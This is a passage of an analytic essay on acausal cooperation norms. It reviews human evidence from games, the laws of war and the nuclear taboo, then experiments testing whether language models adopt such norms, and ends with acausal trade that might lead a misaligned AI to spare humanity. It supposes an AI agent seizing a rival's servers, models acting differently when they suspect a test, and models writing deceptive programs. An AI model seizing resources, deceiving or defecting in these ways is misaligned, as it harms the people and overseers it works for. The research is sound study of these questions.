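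Daley and Sadowski (2017) built a formal model of such players, who behave as if their expectations about their opponents vary with their own choice. They call this behaviour magical thinking, and the model gives each player a number that measures how strong it is. In a simple version, a player believes that the other will copy her choice with probability α, and will otherwise cooperate half the time. At Hofstadter's payoffs, she expects to do better by cooperating if α is more than 3/7, or about 43%. Daley and Sadowski also prove that their model is logically distinct from standard models of altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity, so an experiment could in principle tell them apart.

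*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 1,993 participants, in which people cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection. Altruists would respond this way as well as magical thinkers, so it takes a carefully chosen experiment to tell them apart.

### What if everyone did that?

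Many people who have never heard of decision theory ask a similar-sounding question, "what if everyone did that?" In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied when this question affects moral judgments. They focused on actions that harm nobody if a few people do them but harm everybody if many do.

In the main story, twenty people on holiday fish in the same lake when a powerful new hook becomes available. The lake can support two people using the hook, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use it and knows for certain that nobody else will. In one version, the others aren't interested in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to, but have each decided against it because they are worried about the fish. John's use of the hook harms nobody in either version. Yet 76% of participants found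 it acceptable for him to use the hook when the others weren't interested in catching more fish, and only 44% did when the others were.

A second experiment tested whether participants had inferred from the others' restraint that the group disapproved. This time, all the others refused the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing. When the fish would have died out if many people used the hook, 51% of participants found John's action acceptable, compared with 93% when any number of people could have used it safely. Because the others behaved identically in both versions, participants must have been responding to the imagined consequences.

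This moral reasoning considers what a whole group would do, but it isn't evidential. John already knows what the others will do, so his choice is no evidence about them, and an evidential reasoner could use the hook freely. The participants who condemned him were closer to updateless reasoning, since they judged a policy and held him to it even after he knew that breaking it was safe. They also cared about more than John's own interests. In another version, he runs a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died, yet participants were still less willing to excuse him when the fishermen were tempted too.

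Not everyone thinks this way. When participants judged a series of cases with different numbers of interested people, 55% always found John's action acceptable and 18% never did. The remaining 27% varied their answers as universalising predicts. Among children aged four to eleven, 79% of those who judged two such stories gave the same answer to both, 14% changed their answers in the predicted direction and 6% changed them in the opposite direction. Levine and colleagues warn that the experiment with children tested less of their theory than the experiments with adults did.

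Universalising also matters least for atrocities. Participants accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a good explanation in 77% of their responses to problems like the lake. For direct harms, such as hitting someone, the figure was 52%, while 90% accepted the explanation that the act harmed someone. People can see why murder is wrong without imagining everyone doing it. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same is more useful when each contribution seems harmless, as when many companies each hand slightly more control to AI systems.

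Anyone who asks "What if everybody did that?" must also decide what "that" means. Levine and colleagues ask whether John's rule is that everybody may use the hook, or that everybody named John may. A general could ask what would happen if everybody did as he did, and ask it honestly, yet still get an answer that suits him. He could imagine a world where every commander kills captives who endanger his army, and find that he could accept it.

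### Killing under the laws of war

Critch's premise that people behave badly despite widely shared norms is hardly in doubt, and the details of particular atrocities help explain how this happens. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) begins with an atrocity from the last day of fighting between Japan and the United States.

In June 1945, American incendiary bombs destroyed 22% of the buildings in the Japanese city of Fukuoka. At noon on 15 August, Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender on the radio. A group of officers at Fukuoka listened to the broadcast, then took seventeen captured American airmen outside the city and killed them with swords. They were acting under a 1942 law that treated air raids on Japan as violations of international law. Colonel Yoshinao Sato, who led them, later testified that the law was meant to deter further raids. By the time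 of the killings, there were no more raids to prevent. One officer took care that nobody severed a victim's head, because Japanese tradition regarded this as an insult.

These men knew the norms. They had a legal theory about why their victims had forfeited protection, and they kept a rule of etiquette while committing murder. Of the five steps, the norm failed partly at coverage, because the men made an exception for people who had broken it first. The prospect of punishment didn't stop them either, although their country had just lost the war. A tribunal convicted Sato and 24 others in 1948 and sentenced nine of them to death, but General Douglas MacArthur later commuted the death sentences.

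In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), Morrow finds that states have generally kept the treaties on chemical weapons and generally broken the limits on targeting civilians, while the rules on prisoners of war have worked in some wars and failed in others. He relates these differences to how much opportunity individuals have to break each rule. A government can keep its chemical weapons locked up, but any armed soldier holding a prisoner has a chance to break the law.

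Morrow's theory has two parts, and both resemble steps in the argument about acausal norms. The parties need a shared expectation that everyone will keep the rule, which a public treaty helps to create. Each must also prefer to keep the rule if the others do. Without that preference, the rule fails in practice even when the expectation is shared. A warring state can't appeal to any higher authority, so he thinks the preference comes mainly from reciprocity, with each side holding back because the other could retaliate. *Acausal normalcy* offers another way to create the shared expectation, but it does much less to replace the threat of retaliation.

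In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) examined every war between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than states that had not. They found none for democracies either, or for wars in which both sides had signed. Ethnic and religious differences between the two sides also didn't explain the killing.

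Strategy did explain the killing of civilians. According to *Covenants Without the Sword*, states kill civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. Killing was significantly higher in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against insurgents and wars for expansive aims. The evidential condition for cooperating depends partly on how much a party would lose by cooperating, and these are the wars in which leaders believe they would lose most by showing restraint.

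The two bodies of research disagree less than they seem to, because Morrow's measure covers a range of rules, and he finds that protecting civilians is among those states keep least. They do disagree about democracies. Morrow finds that democracies that ratify a treaty are more likely to comply with it, whereas ratification makes no difference to how other states behave. He also reports in *Order within anarchy* that compliance and reciprocity are stronger when both sides have ratified.

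Neither result shows what effect the treaties had. States that already intend to behave well may be more likely to sign, which would make treaties look more effective than they are. States that expect a brutal war might also sign in the hope of protection, which would make treaties look less effective than they are. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton describes the research as conflicting and thinks the limits of such observational studies have held it back. His survey experiment gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same.

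Where researchers do find restraint, they usually trace it to consequences that a causal reasoner would also care about. In *Third Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, Appel and Prorok trace it to the trade or support that a combatant might lose from outside states. The International Criminal Court can make a government's promises credible because it can punish the people who break them. Simmons and Danner find that ratifying the treaty that created the court is associated with tentative steps towards less violence, particularly in countries whose governments would otherwise have trouble making credible promises.

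### The Genocide Convention and killing today

The Genocide Convention, which states adopted in 1948, has wide formal support and now binds about 150 of them. Cambodia had joined before the Khmer Rouge took power in 1975, and between one and a half and two million people died under Khmer Rouge rule. Rwanda had also joined before 1994, when the organisers of the genocide there had at least half a million people killed in about a hundred days. In 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed around 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, and the International Court of Justice later ruled that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide.

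Governments accused of genocide dispute the facts or say that the killing was something else. They almost never defend genocide. In January 2025, the United States determined that the Rapid Support Forces had committed genocide in Sudan, which the group denied. That September, a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, and Israel rejected the finding. So the disagreement is usually about whether the norm applies, even between parties who would agree that genocide is bad.

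The Convention's definition leaves room for such arguments because it covers the destruction of national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, but not political ones. Many victims of the Khmer Rouge belonged to the same ethnic group as their killers and died as supposed political enemies, so their deaths don't fit the definition easily. The states that wrote the Convention could negotiate its wording for years, but agents that can't communicate would have to arrive at the same exceptions separately, or each would think the others were breaking the rule.

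Recent figures don't suggest that the problem is disappearing. In June 2025, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, reported about 160,000 deaths from organised violence in 2024, in fighting and in attacks on civilians. It counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946. About 14,000 of the dead were civilians killed in deliberate attacks by governments or armed groups. This figure is a minimum, because researchers often can't establish whether a victim was a civilian or whether an attack was deliberate.

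These figures don't show how many people would have died without the Convention. Historians also rarely learn of massacres that a norm prevented, because the only trace might be a discarded plan.

### The nuclear taboo

The best evidence of a powerful norm against mass killing may be that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this. The United States fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without using nuclear weapons, even though some of its enemies had none. She found that American leaders increasingly regarded using such weapons as unthinkable for a civilised country, partly because of pressure from protest movements and other governments.

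Other scholars call it a tradition. They argue that leaders held back because the weapons had limited military use in those wars, or because using them would set a precedent that might later be used against their own country. The difference matters here because a tradition based on self-interest should end when restraint no longer serves that interest, while a taboo should still restrain leaders in at least some of those cases.

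Survey experiments suggest that the American public would readily support using nuclear weapons for a military advantage. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) described a terrorist laboratory that the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. When the two were equally likely to succeed, fewer than one in five respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half preferred it, so most of these respondents' reluctance was practical.

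In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war in which invading Iran would kill 20,000 American soldiers, while a nuclear attack that killed 100,000 civilians in an Iranian city might end the war. About 60% said they would approve of the nuclear attack. Approval hardly changed when civilian deaths rose to two million.

*The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery 2020) repeated this study with some changes. It found that most Americans do think it wrong to target civilians, and that support for the bombing fell when the survey prompted people to think about ethics or law. The original respondents may therefore have held the norm without applying it to the survey question. That would be easier to fix than not knowing the norm or not caring about it, since a reminder may be enough. The drop in support is also the strongest evidence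 here for Critch's modest hope that reflecting on shared norms makes people somewhat kinder.

None of these respondents controlled nuclear weapons, and Tannenwald's theory was mainly about leaders. Pressure from advisers and allies, and concern about how they will be remembered, can make presidents observe a taboo that the public holds only weakly. But if the taboo depends on those pressures, it is a poor model for a norm between agents who will never hear from one another.

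### Whether violence has declined

If moral reasoning gradually improved conduct, violence might fall over the centuries. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it has, both over the long run and in the decades since 1945. Most of his explanations are causal, such as stronger states and the growth of trade, which gives people a stake in keeping others alive. But he also credits what he calls the escalator of reason. In his view, people who argue about how to treat one another find it hard to defend putting their own interests first just because those interests are theirs, so their rules become more impartial. This is fairly close to Critch's idea that moral philosophy is a rough search for rules that everyone could accept.

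Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, objected that the data on war can't support such a trend. They analysed conflicts over about two thousand years and found that a few enormous wars account for a very large share of all deaths. The average over any ordinary period is therefore a poor guide to the true risk, because the period probably doesn't include one of the worst wars. They found no sign that large wars had become less frequent.

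The long peace since 1945 is only mild evidence that large wars have become less frequent. Suppose wars that kill more than ten million people break out at random, once a century on average. The chance of getting through the eighty years from 1945 to 2025 without one is then 45%. If better norms had halved the rate to once in two centuries, the chance would be 67%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now be only about 60% confident in the lower one. It would take several more centuries without such a war to make the evidence strong.

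This objection is much weaker for kinds of violence that happen often and kill or injure few people at a time. There are thousands of separate cases of homicide and judicial torture, so a large fall in either is unlikely to be luck. Pinker's case for moral progress is better supported there. But the violence that matters most for existential catastrophe is the rarest, and homicide and judicial torture can decline while the worst possible war becomes deadlier.

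### Separating the acausal part

Even a proven decline in atrocities wouldn't show what acausal reasoning had contributed. Upbringing, law and fear of reprisal all support the same rules, and the historical record shows only the combined result.

Experiments can remove some of these other influences. In the one-shot games, players are anonymous and nobody can retaliate, and comparing choices made when the other player's move is hidden with those made when it is known removes most of the effect of kindness. The remaining effect is the fall in the last column of the earlier table, which was between 2 and 21 percentage points. This is closer to an upper limit on acausal reasoning in those games than an estimate of it, because some of the fall probably comes from people not thinking the choice through. The stakes were also small, and students who give up a few dollars because they vaguely sense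 that others will do the same might not risk a battle for that reason.

Those students also bring their ordinary habits into the laboratory. After twenty years among people who remember favours, a student may cooperate with an anonymous stranger because cooperating usually benefits them, even though the experiment has removed the usual consequences.

The historical record may even overstate how well a norm backed only by acausal reasoning would work. Reciprocity, public opinion and sometimes a tribunal supported the Geneva Conventions, and states still killed civilians when they thought it would help them win. A rule with none of that support would presumably restrain the same leaders less. This inference applies to people with ordinary human motives, but it would be much weaker for agents that cared about distant regions and chose evidentially, since hardly anyone in the record is known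 to have done both.

There is no historical record for extinction, because every atrocity and war that historians have studied left survivors. Even a norm that had reliably prevented massacres might fail against a disaster that nobody intends, or one that a single group could cause without an army's cooperation. Genocides have usually needed thousands of participants, many of whom could refuse, desert or hide someone, whereas whoever released an engineered disease might not need to persuade anyone.

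## Whether AI systems would find and follow such norms

Human conduct is weak evidence of how AI systems would behave, because they may come to reason differently from people. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms. Bostrom thinks superintelligences would presumably recognise the reasons for respecting cosmic norms. He expects them to comply if those reasons are prudential, but if the reasons are moral, compliance may depend on whether a superintelligence cares about morality for its own sake.

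These views are compatible. Critch is writing about AI technologies in general, while Bostrom's claim covers only superintelligences and only reasons to comply that really exist. Neither would be surprised by an AI that worked out the norms perfectly and found nothing to gain from them. They would clearly disagree only if complying usually benefits the AI, because Bostrom would then expect superintelligences to comply and Critch might still doubt that they would.

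### From understanding to costly action

An AI can accept part of the case for a norm and still break it. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's computing could take over a rival's servers without anyone noticing.

| Stage | What the AI does |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding | It can explain why agents out of contact might settle on a rule against crossing boundaries without consent |
| Endorsement | It recommends the rule when someone asks |
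| Action | It leaves the servers alone when it has enough of its own |
| Costly action | It leaves them alone even though it will fail at its task without them |

Greater intelligence mainly helps an AI understand cooperation norms. Critch notes in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* that an intelligent being can ignore shared morality if it is free enough and not interested enough in being moral. An AI that developers have trained to give answers people like can also easily endorse the norms without following them. Avoiding catastrophe depends mostly on whether an AI follows the norms when that means giving up a great deal, as it would for an AI in a position to seize power.

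### Whether breaking the norms would be a mistake

A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* asked Critch whether AI systems that don't follow the norms could achieve their goals better by following them. If so, a sufficiently capable AI might start following them on its own.

Whether an AI would find and follow such norms depends on what it wants and how it reasons. An AI that wants paperclips only in its own region, or that reasons causally, makes no mistake by its own standards when it ignores distant agents. An AI that wants paperclips everywhere and reasons evidentially may be making a mistake if its choice is good enough evidence about what agents who could make paperclips elsewhere will do.

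An AI that still needs partners also has the ordinary reasons to comply that Critch's later essay gives, such as avoiding retaliation and the continuing burden of hostile relations. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Acausal normalcy* thought that interest in acausal cooperation falls as power grows, and would probably vanish in a being that knew it had no equal. The commenter said this effect is weakened because powerful beings may be unsure where they rank, and because others may punish defectors out of pride or honour even when this harms them. But the commenter saw no reason to expect these factors to cancel the effect exactly.

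Even an AI that followed the norms might not be kind to people. The LessWrong reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* took it to imply that a norm-following paperclip-maximiser would be nice to humans to some degree, and thought this was far from clear. In an experiment on current language models, following cosmic norms and protecting humans are separate choices.

### A simulated moral parliament

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a 2026 project, tested whether a constitution, a written set of principles for an AI's conduct, could steer AI models towards the reasoning behind evidential cooperation in large worlds. The first version had 37 clauses and imitated the principles that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had described publicly in 2022 and 2023.

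Six simulated delegates then proposed changes to every clause. Five represented Kantian ethics, consequentialism, contractualism, virtue ethics and the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. A final step combined their 222 amendments into a single document. The experimenter produced two constitutions, one with a 10% credence that the cosmic host exists and one with a 90% credence. Claude models did most of the writing.

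Each model read a constitution in its prompt and then chose answers to 30 scenarios, which language models had also written, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. One answer prioritised human welfare, another reducing suffering, and another conforming to cosmic norms, whatever those might be, so a model that chose cosmic norms had to pass over the answer that favoured humans. The experimenter had also written an answer favouring fair procedure but left it out of the tests.

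Without a constitution, the models rarely chose the cosmic answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose it 18% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 chose it between 0% and 11% of the time and mostly favoured reducing suffering. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 chose it between 3% and 7% of the time and leaned towards human welfare, Opus 4.5 much more strongly than 4.6.

The effect of the 90% constitution varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, and its cosmic answers rose by 3 percentage points. Opus 4.5's answers favouring human welfare fell by 18 points, but its answers favouring reducing suffering rose by 15 and its cosmic answers by only 4 (figures are rounded). Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 10 points towards cosmic norms. GPT-5.4 was among the most resistant models, and GPT-5.1 became less likely to choose the cosmic answer.

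Gemini 3 Pro was the most steerable leading commercial model apart from the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The 90% constitution raised its share of cosmic answers from 18% to 35%, and the 10% constitution reduced it to about 3%. Even with the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro ranked the cosmic answer last 53% of the time.

Most of these figures come from three runs of each scenario, so a model's figure moves by 3.3 points if it changes its answer to one scenario in all three runs. The shift in Opus 4.6 is equivalent to changing its answer to about one scenario, and the shift in Gemini 3 Pro to about five.

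### Reasoning or imitation

A model might choose the cosmic answer because it follows the argument, or because a prompt full of aliens and simulations makes cosmic answers seem appropriate. To separate these explanations, the experimenter wrote another constitution without cosmic language or any mention of human welfare, keeping only the reasoning about policies, such as keeping commitments and asking what would happen if all similar agents adopted the same rule. The table shows the change in cosmic answers, in percentage points, compared with no constitution.

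| Model | 90% constitution | Policy reasoning only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | +25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 | +26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 | +20 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | about +30 | about +30 |

The effect therefore didn't weaken when the aliens were removed, and usually became stronger. This is some evidence that Gemini responds to the argument itself. But the policy-only constitution also lacked the 90% version's rule that put preventing severe suffering above everything else, which had blocked some cosmic answers. In one scenario, the cosmic option involved trillions of suffering simulated beings, and several models switched away from it when they read the 90% constitution.

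To justify its switch, a version of the Chinese model Qwen3 that reasons at length before answering wrote that similar agents everywhere would destroy the basis for cosmic coordination if they accepted suffering as collateral damage. A version without the extra reasoning kept the cosmic answer. So at least one model used acausal reasoning to reject cruelty, roughly as Critch would hope, though this happened in a single scenario.

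The experimenter also gave models a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases, published by Oesterheld and colleagues in 2024. With the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards the evidential view, Claude Opus 4.5's moved 12 and GPT-5.1's moved 6. Opus 4.5 became noticeably more evidential, but its support for cosmic norms hardly increased, so accepting the decision theory doesn't by itself lead a model to accept the norms. OLMo Instruct moved towards the causal view, and OLMo Think often gave no clear answer. The OLMo models' large shifts in the table are therefore poor evidence that they understood why anyone would follow cosmic norms.

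Longer conversations revealed other failures. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated Bostrom's paper, the copy instructed to be slightly more sympathetic to the cosmic host had essentially given up by the 24th turn. In a panel discussion, Gemini 3 Pro read the 10% constitution and insisted that it gave the cosmic host a credence of 90%. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 corrected it with exact quotations, but in one of two runs Gemini never backed down. The experimenter couldn't rule out an error in the code, and the behaviour later stopped. If the behaviour was genuine, it shows that an AI can endorse a norm enthusiastically while misreading its text.

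The experimenter calls the work exploratory and lists several other weaknesses. A constitution in a prompt may be too weak to overcome a model's safety training, so training a model on the same document could produce different results. Because language models wrote both the constitutions and the scenarios, the tests may measure how models respond to one another's science fiction. It would be useful to give Gemini a constitution of similar length and wording but with the argument scrambled. If its answers changed just as much, the original change would not be evidence that Gemini had followed the argument.

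### Cooperating with similar models

A prisoner's dilemma tests acausal reasoning more directly, because the payoffs are explicit and nobody has to interpret cosmic norms. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single round, with ten samples for each condition. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, except in one condition where they didn't mention similarity.

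When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. This is the best evidence for Critch's suspicion that AI systems won't find these reasons automatically. Their training data presumably included a good deal about superrationality, but the models didn't use it until the prompt gave them a reason to.

Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cooperated more as the similarity score rose. They always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached a point between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often treating the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't control, as a causal reasoner would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the score was 80%, but stopped cooperating as the score rose further. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected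 at every score.

These results come closer to what Hofstadter hoped for than his friends' choices did. Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the players' written reasoning. Reasoning that resembled superrationality became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent, while pursuit of the model's own payoff was important throughout. The models that cooperated apparently did so for prudential reasons, the same reasons Bostrom expects to motivate a superintelligence.

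The similarity they needed depended on what they thought the other player would do when it didn't copy them. At Hofstadter's payoffs, if the other player copies your choice with probability *X*, the thresholds for *X* are as follows.

| If the other player doesn't copy you, it | Cooperating pays if *X* is more than |
| --- | --- |
| Defects | 33% |
| Cooperates | 50% |
| Does the opposite of whatever you do | 71% |

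Most models that did this calculation assumed that a player who didn't copy them would defect. A few assumed that such a player would do the opposite of whatever they did, which gives the same 71% threshold as when the evidential reasoner plays a near-copy.

Kundu and colleagues also built a formal model in which agents share a practice and each considers departing from it. Each agent assumes that each of the others would make the same departure with probability *b*, and the practice is stable if no agent expects to gain by departing. When *b* is 0, each agent assumes that the others would carry on as before, as in the usual analysis, and a stable practice is a Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, the only stable practices are those that give each agent the most it could get if everyone acted alike.

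For values in between, they prove that an agent's payoff under a stable practice falls short of that best result by at most *R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹), where *n* is the number of agents and *R* is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. If *b* is 0.9, this limit is 10% of *R* for two agents but 86% for twenty, which guarantees very little. In the experiments, cooperation also became very difficult with more than two players. These results are discouraging for norms meant to hold among enormous numbers of civilisations, although the formula gives only a worst case.

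### Where the similarity comes from

The cooperation depended on a similarity score in the prompt, which some models interpreted unreliably. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a score but gave no value for it. Describing the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity made some models cooperate much less, although the underlying facts were the same.

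When the models judged similarity for themselves by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they cooperated more consistently, but they also regularly concluded that they were very alike. A hostile agent could exploit this by producing reasoning that looks familiar and then defecting against whoever trusted it. Distant civilisations couldn't exchange reasoning, so an AI would have to estimate its similarity to them with much less evidence than these models had.

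People would also benefit little from this kind of cooperation, since an AI would probably be more similar to other AIs than to humans. A study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, cited by Kundu and colleagues, found that an agent's cooperation depends on whether it expects the other player to reach the same conclusion, not on whether the two are the same model. Humans might therefore benefit a little more, since they could reason the same way as an AI on some questions. But the six models whose cooperation rose with the similarity score gave the other player nothing when the score was 0%.

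Language models can also cooperate by reading each other's programs, as FairBot does. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs that could inspect their opponents' code. The models wrote some cooperative programs and some deceptive ones. Access to an opponent's code therefore doesn't ensure that models behave well, even when they are skilled enough to use it.

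### Norms learned in a group

An AI might also pick up a norm by interacting with others who follow it. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents play ten rounds of a shared-fund game. The game tripled all contributions and divided the total equally, so an agent got back only 0.3 tokens for each token it put in. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Some groups included one or two simple programs that always contributed everything.

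Without these generous programs, contributions typically started at around 55% of the agents' wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One generous program nearly stopped the decline, and two reversed it. But the agents contributed less relative to what they expected from others when generous programs were present, so they were partly taking advantage of the generosity.

After ten rounds, Hu and colleagues moved each agent to a single game with nine strangers and no generous programs. Most agents returned to pursuing their own interests. GPT-4.1 had been the most sensitive to an audience, giving more than it expected others to give when the group could see each agent's contribution and two generous programs were present. The researchers conclude that the agents had complied with a local norm without adopting it.

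An agent that changes its behaviour among strangers may still be following a norm, such as "contribute when others do", which is widespread among people. The result matters more for acausal norms, which are supposed to work when an agent has no history with the others and nobody is watching.

The agents also had an acausal reason to contribute. All the ordinary agents in a group ran on the same model, with settings that removed deliberate randomness, so their choices were probably strongly correlated. In a group of ten such agents, an evidential reasoner would gain by contributing if each unit it contributed raised the amount it expected from each other agent by more than about 0.26 units (0.3 + 9 × 0.3 × 0.26 ≈ 1). The prompts covered the rules, each agent's wealth and the previous round's results, which gave the agents little reason to think of this. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the models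 apparently didn't find the argument when nobody pointed them towards it.

A reminder can help AI systems follow such norms. In an earlier experiment, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had language models share resources such as a fishing lake. Most groups used up the resource, and even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups lasted significantly longer when the prompt told agents what would happen if everybody took as much as they were considering. People consider the same question when they universalise, which they also do unevenly. Developers could build such reminders into AI systems, though the systems could still ignore them.

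### From answers to real stakes

None of these experiments required a model to give up anything that clearly mattered to it. Models lost nothing by choosing the cosmic answer in the scenarios, and the points or tokens they gave up in the games had no use outside the game. The tests therefore provide some evidence about whether models understand and endorse the norms, and whether they act on them when little is at stake, but almost none about whether they would make a real sacrifice to follow them. The Americans who approved of bombing Iran in a survey were in a similar position, since they didn't have to act on their answers.

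An AI's answers could be closer to its conduct than a person's in one respect. When a company uses a language model as an agent, the same model that answers questions also chooses what to do next, and a constitution in its prompt can influence both. But an agent in the middle of a long task is using tools to pursue a goal, and it may not treat the situation as a moral question. It may also behave differently if it suspects a test. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* has since added two games meant to check whether the constitutions change a model's strategic behaviour as well as its stated opinions. One is a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only by working together.

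A better test of whether an agent will make sacrifices would put it in the position of the one managing the company's computing. Researchers could give it a demanding task inside a sealed system, give it the option of finishing sooner by taking resources from another agent that couldn't retaliate, and vary how much it would lose by refusing. They could compare agents that had read an acausal argument against taking the resources with agents that had read an ordinary rule of the same length. If the two groups behaved alike, the acausal argument would have had no more effect than the ordinary rule.

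Newer models could also behave differently from those in these studies. The newest models in the constitution experiments were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and their developers had all announced stronger ones by October 2026. Several of the models in the similarity experiments were small, cheap versions. Results can go out of date quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more concerned with human welfare than Gemini 3 Pro and responded less to the 90% constitution, though just as much to policy reasoning alone.

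More capable models may tend to look more favourably on evidential decision theory. Anthropic reported this trend in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues quote, and Oesterheld and colleagues had reported it in 2025. If this trend continues, advanced AIs that care about distant places may be much more open to acausal reasons than most people are.

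## Whether acausal trade would lead a misaligned AI to spare humanity

An AI that cares about what happens in distant places might spare humanity in exchange for someone there advancing its goals. In some worlds, people may succeed in building an aligned AI, one that shares its makers' goals. They could then devote a small share of their resources to the goals of misaligned AIs that had taken over other worlds and left the people there alive. Nothing would pass between the worlds, so this would be an acausal trade. This is the most specific proposal for how acausal cooperation could prevent human extinction.

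The other worlds might be distant planets or other branches of history. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, whenever a quantum event could go several ways, each outcome happens in a separate branch. Each branch's weight is proportional to the probability of its outcome. People in one branch can't contact people in another.

Both sides could gain because they value planets differently. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible doesn't mind which planet they are on. Most people would care far more about saving everyone on Earth than about owning one more empty planet. So the humans who succeeded could offer several planets for each one an AI left alone, and the AI would end up with more paperclips in total.

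### The price of leaving Earth alone

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, estimates how much energy it would give up by sparing Earth. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but left a gap so that Earth still had daylight, it would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or about one part in two billion. He got the number from an AI model, but dividing the area of Earth's disc (6,400 kilometres in radius) by the area of a sphere the radius of Earth's orbit (150 million kilometres) gives the same fraction.

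He argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave humanity the sunlight merely because it would lose little by doing so. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to. Humanity couldn't earn the sunlight by working either, unless people could do more with it than the superintelligence could. The bargain between worlds offers a way around this, because someone else would compensate the superintelligence.

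How much successful humans would have to give misaligned AIs depends on how common success is. Let *s* be the weight of the worlds where humans succeed, so misaligned AIs control the remaining 1 − *s*. Let *f* be the share of their resources that successful humans give, and *e* the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing humanity. For simplicity, assume that every world has the same resources, that AIs value resources in proportion to their amount, and that there are *N* equally common kinds of misaligned AI, each of which gets an equal share of what the humans give.

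Across all the worlds, each kind of AI receives *sf*/*N* and gives up (1 − *s*)*e*/*N*. It gains from the bargain if

*f* > *e*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The number of kinds of AI cancels out, because a larger variety divides both the compensation and the sacrifices. If *e* is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and *s* is 0.1, successful humans must give more than about four billionths of what they have. If *s* is 10⁻¹², they would have to give about 450 times everything they have, so no amount they could offer would be enough.

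However, Yudkowsky's figure is a share of one star's output, and an AI that could leave the Solar System would compare Earth with everything it could reach. It might then care more about delay than about losing the planet, since turning all of Earth into a factory might be the quickest way to launch probes. David Matolcsi (2024), who defends the bargain in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach for ever, which is one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If alien civilisations are also expanding, Matolcsi puts the loss at up to one part in a hundred million.

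The table applies the formula to these amounts. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and the bargain's best-known critic, estimates that a single star is 2⁻⁷⁵ of the reachable universe.

| What sparing humanity costs the AI | *e* | Payment needed if *s* is 10% | Payment needed if *s* is one in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth's sunlight, if the AI stays in the Solar System | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 45% of everything |
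| A year's delay, without aliens | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 20% of everything |
| A year's delay, with aliens | 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | More than everything |
| One star out of the reachable universe | 3 × 10⁻²³ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

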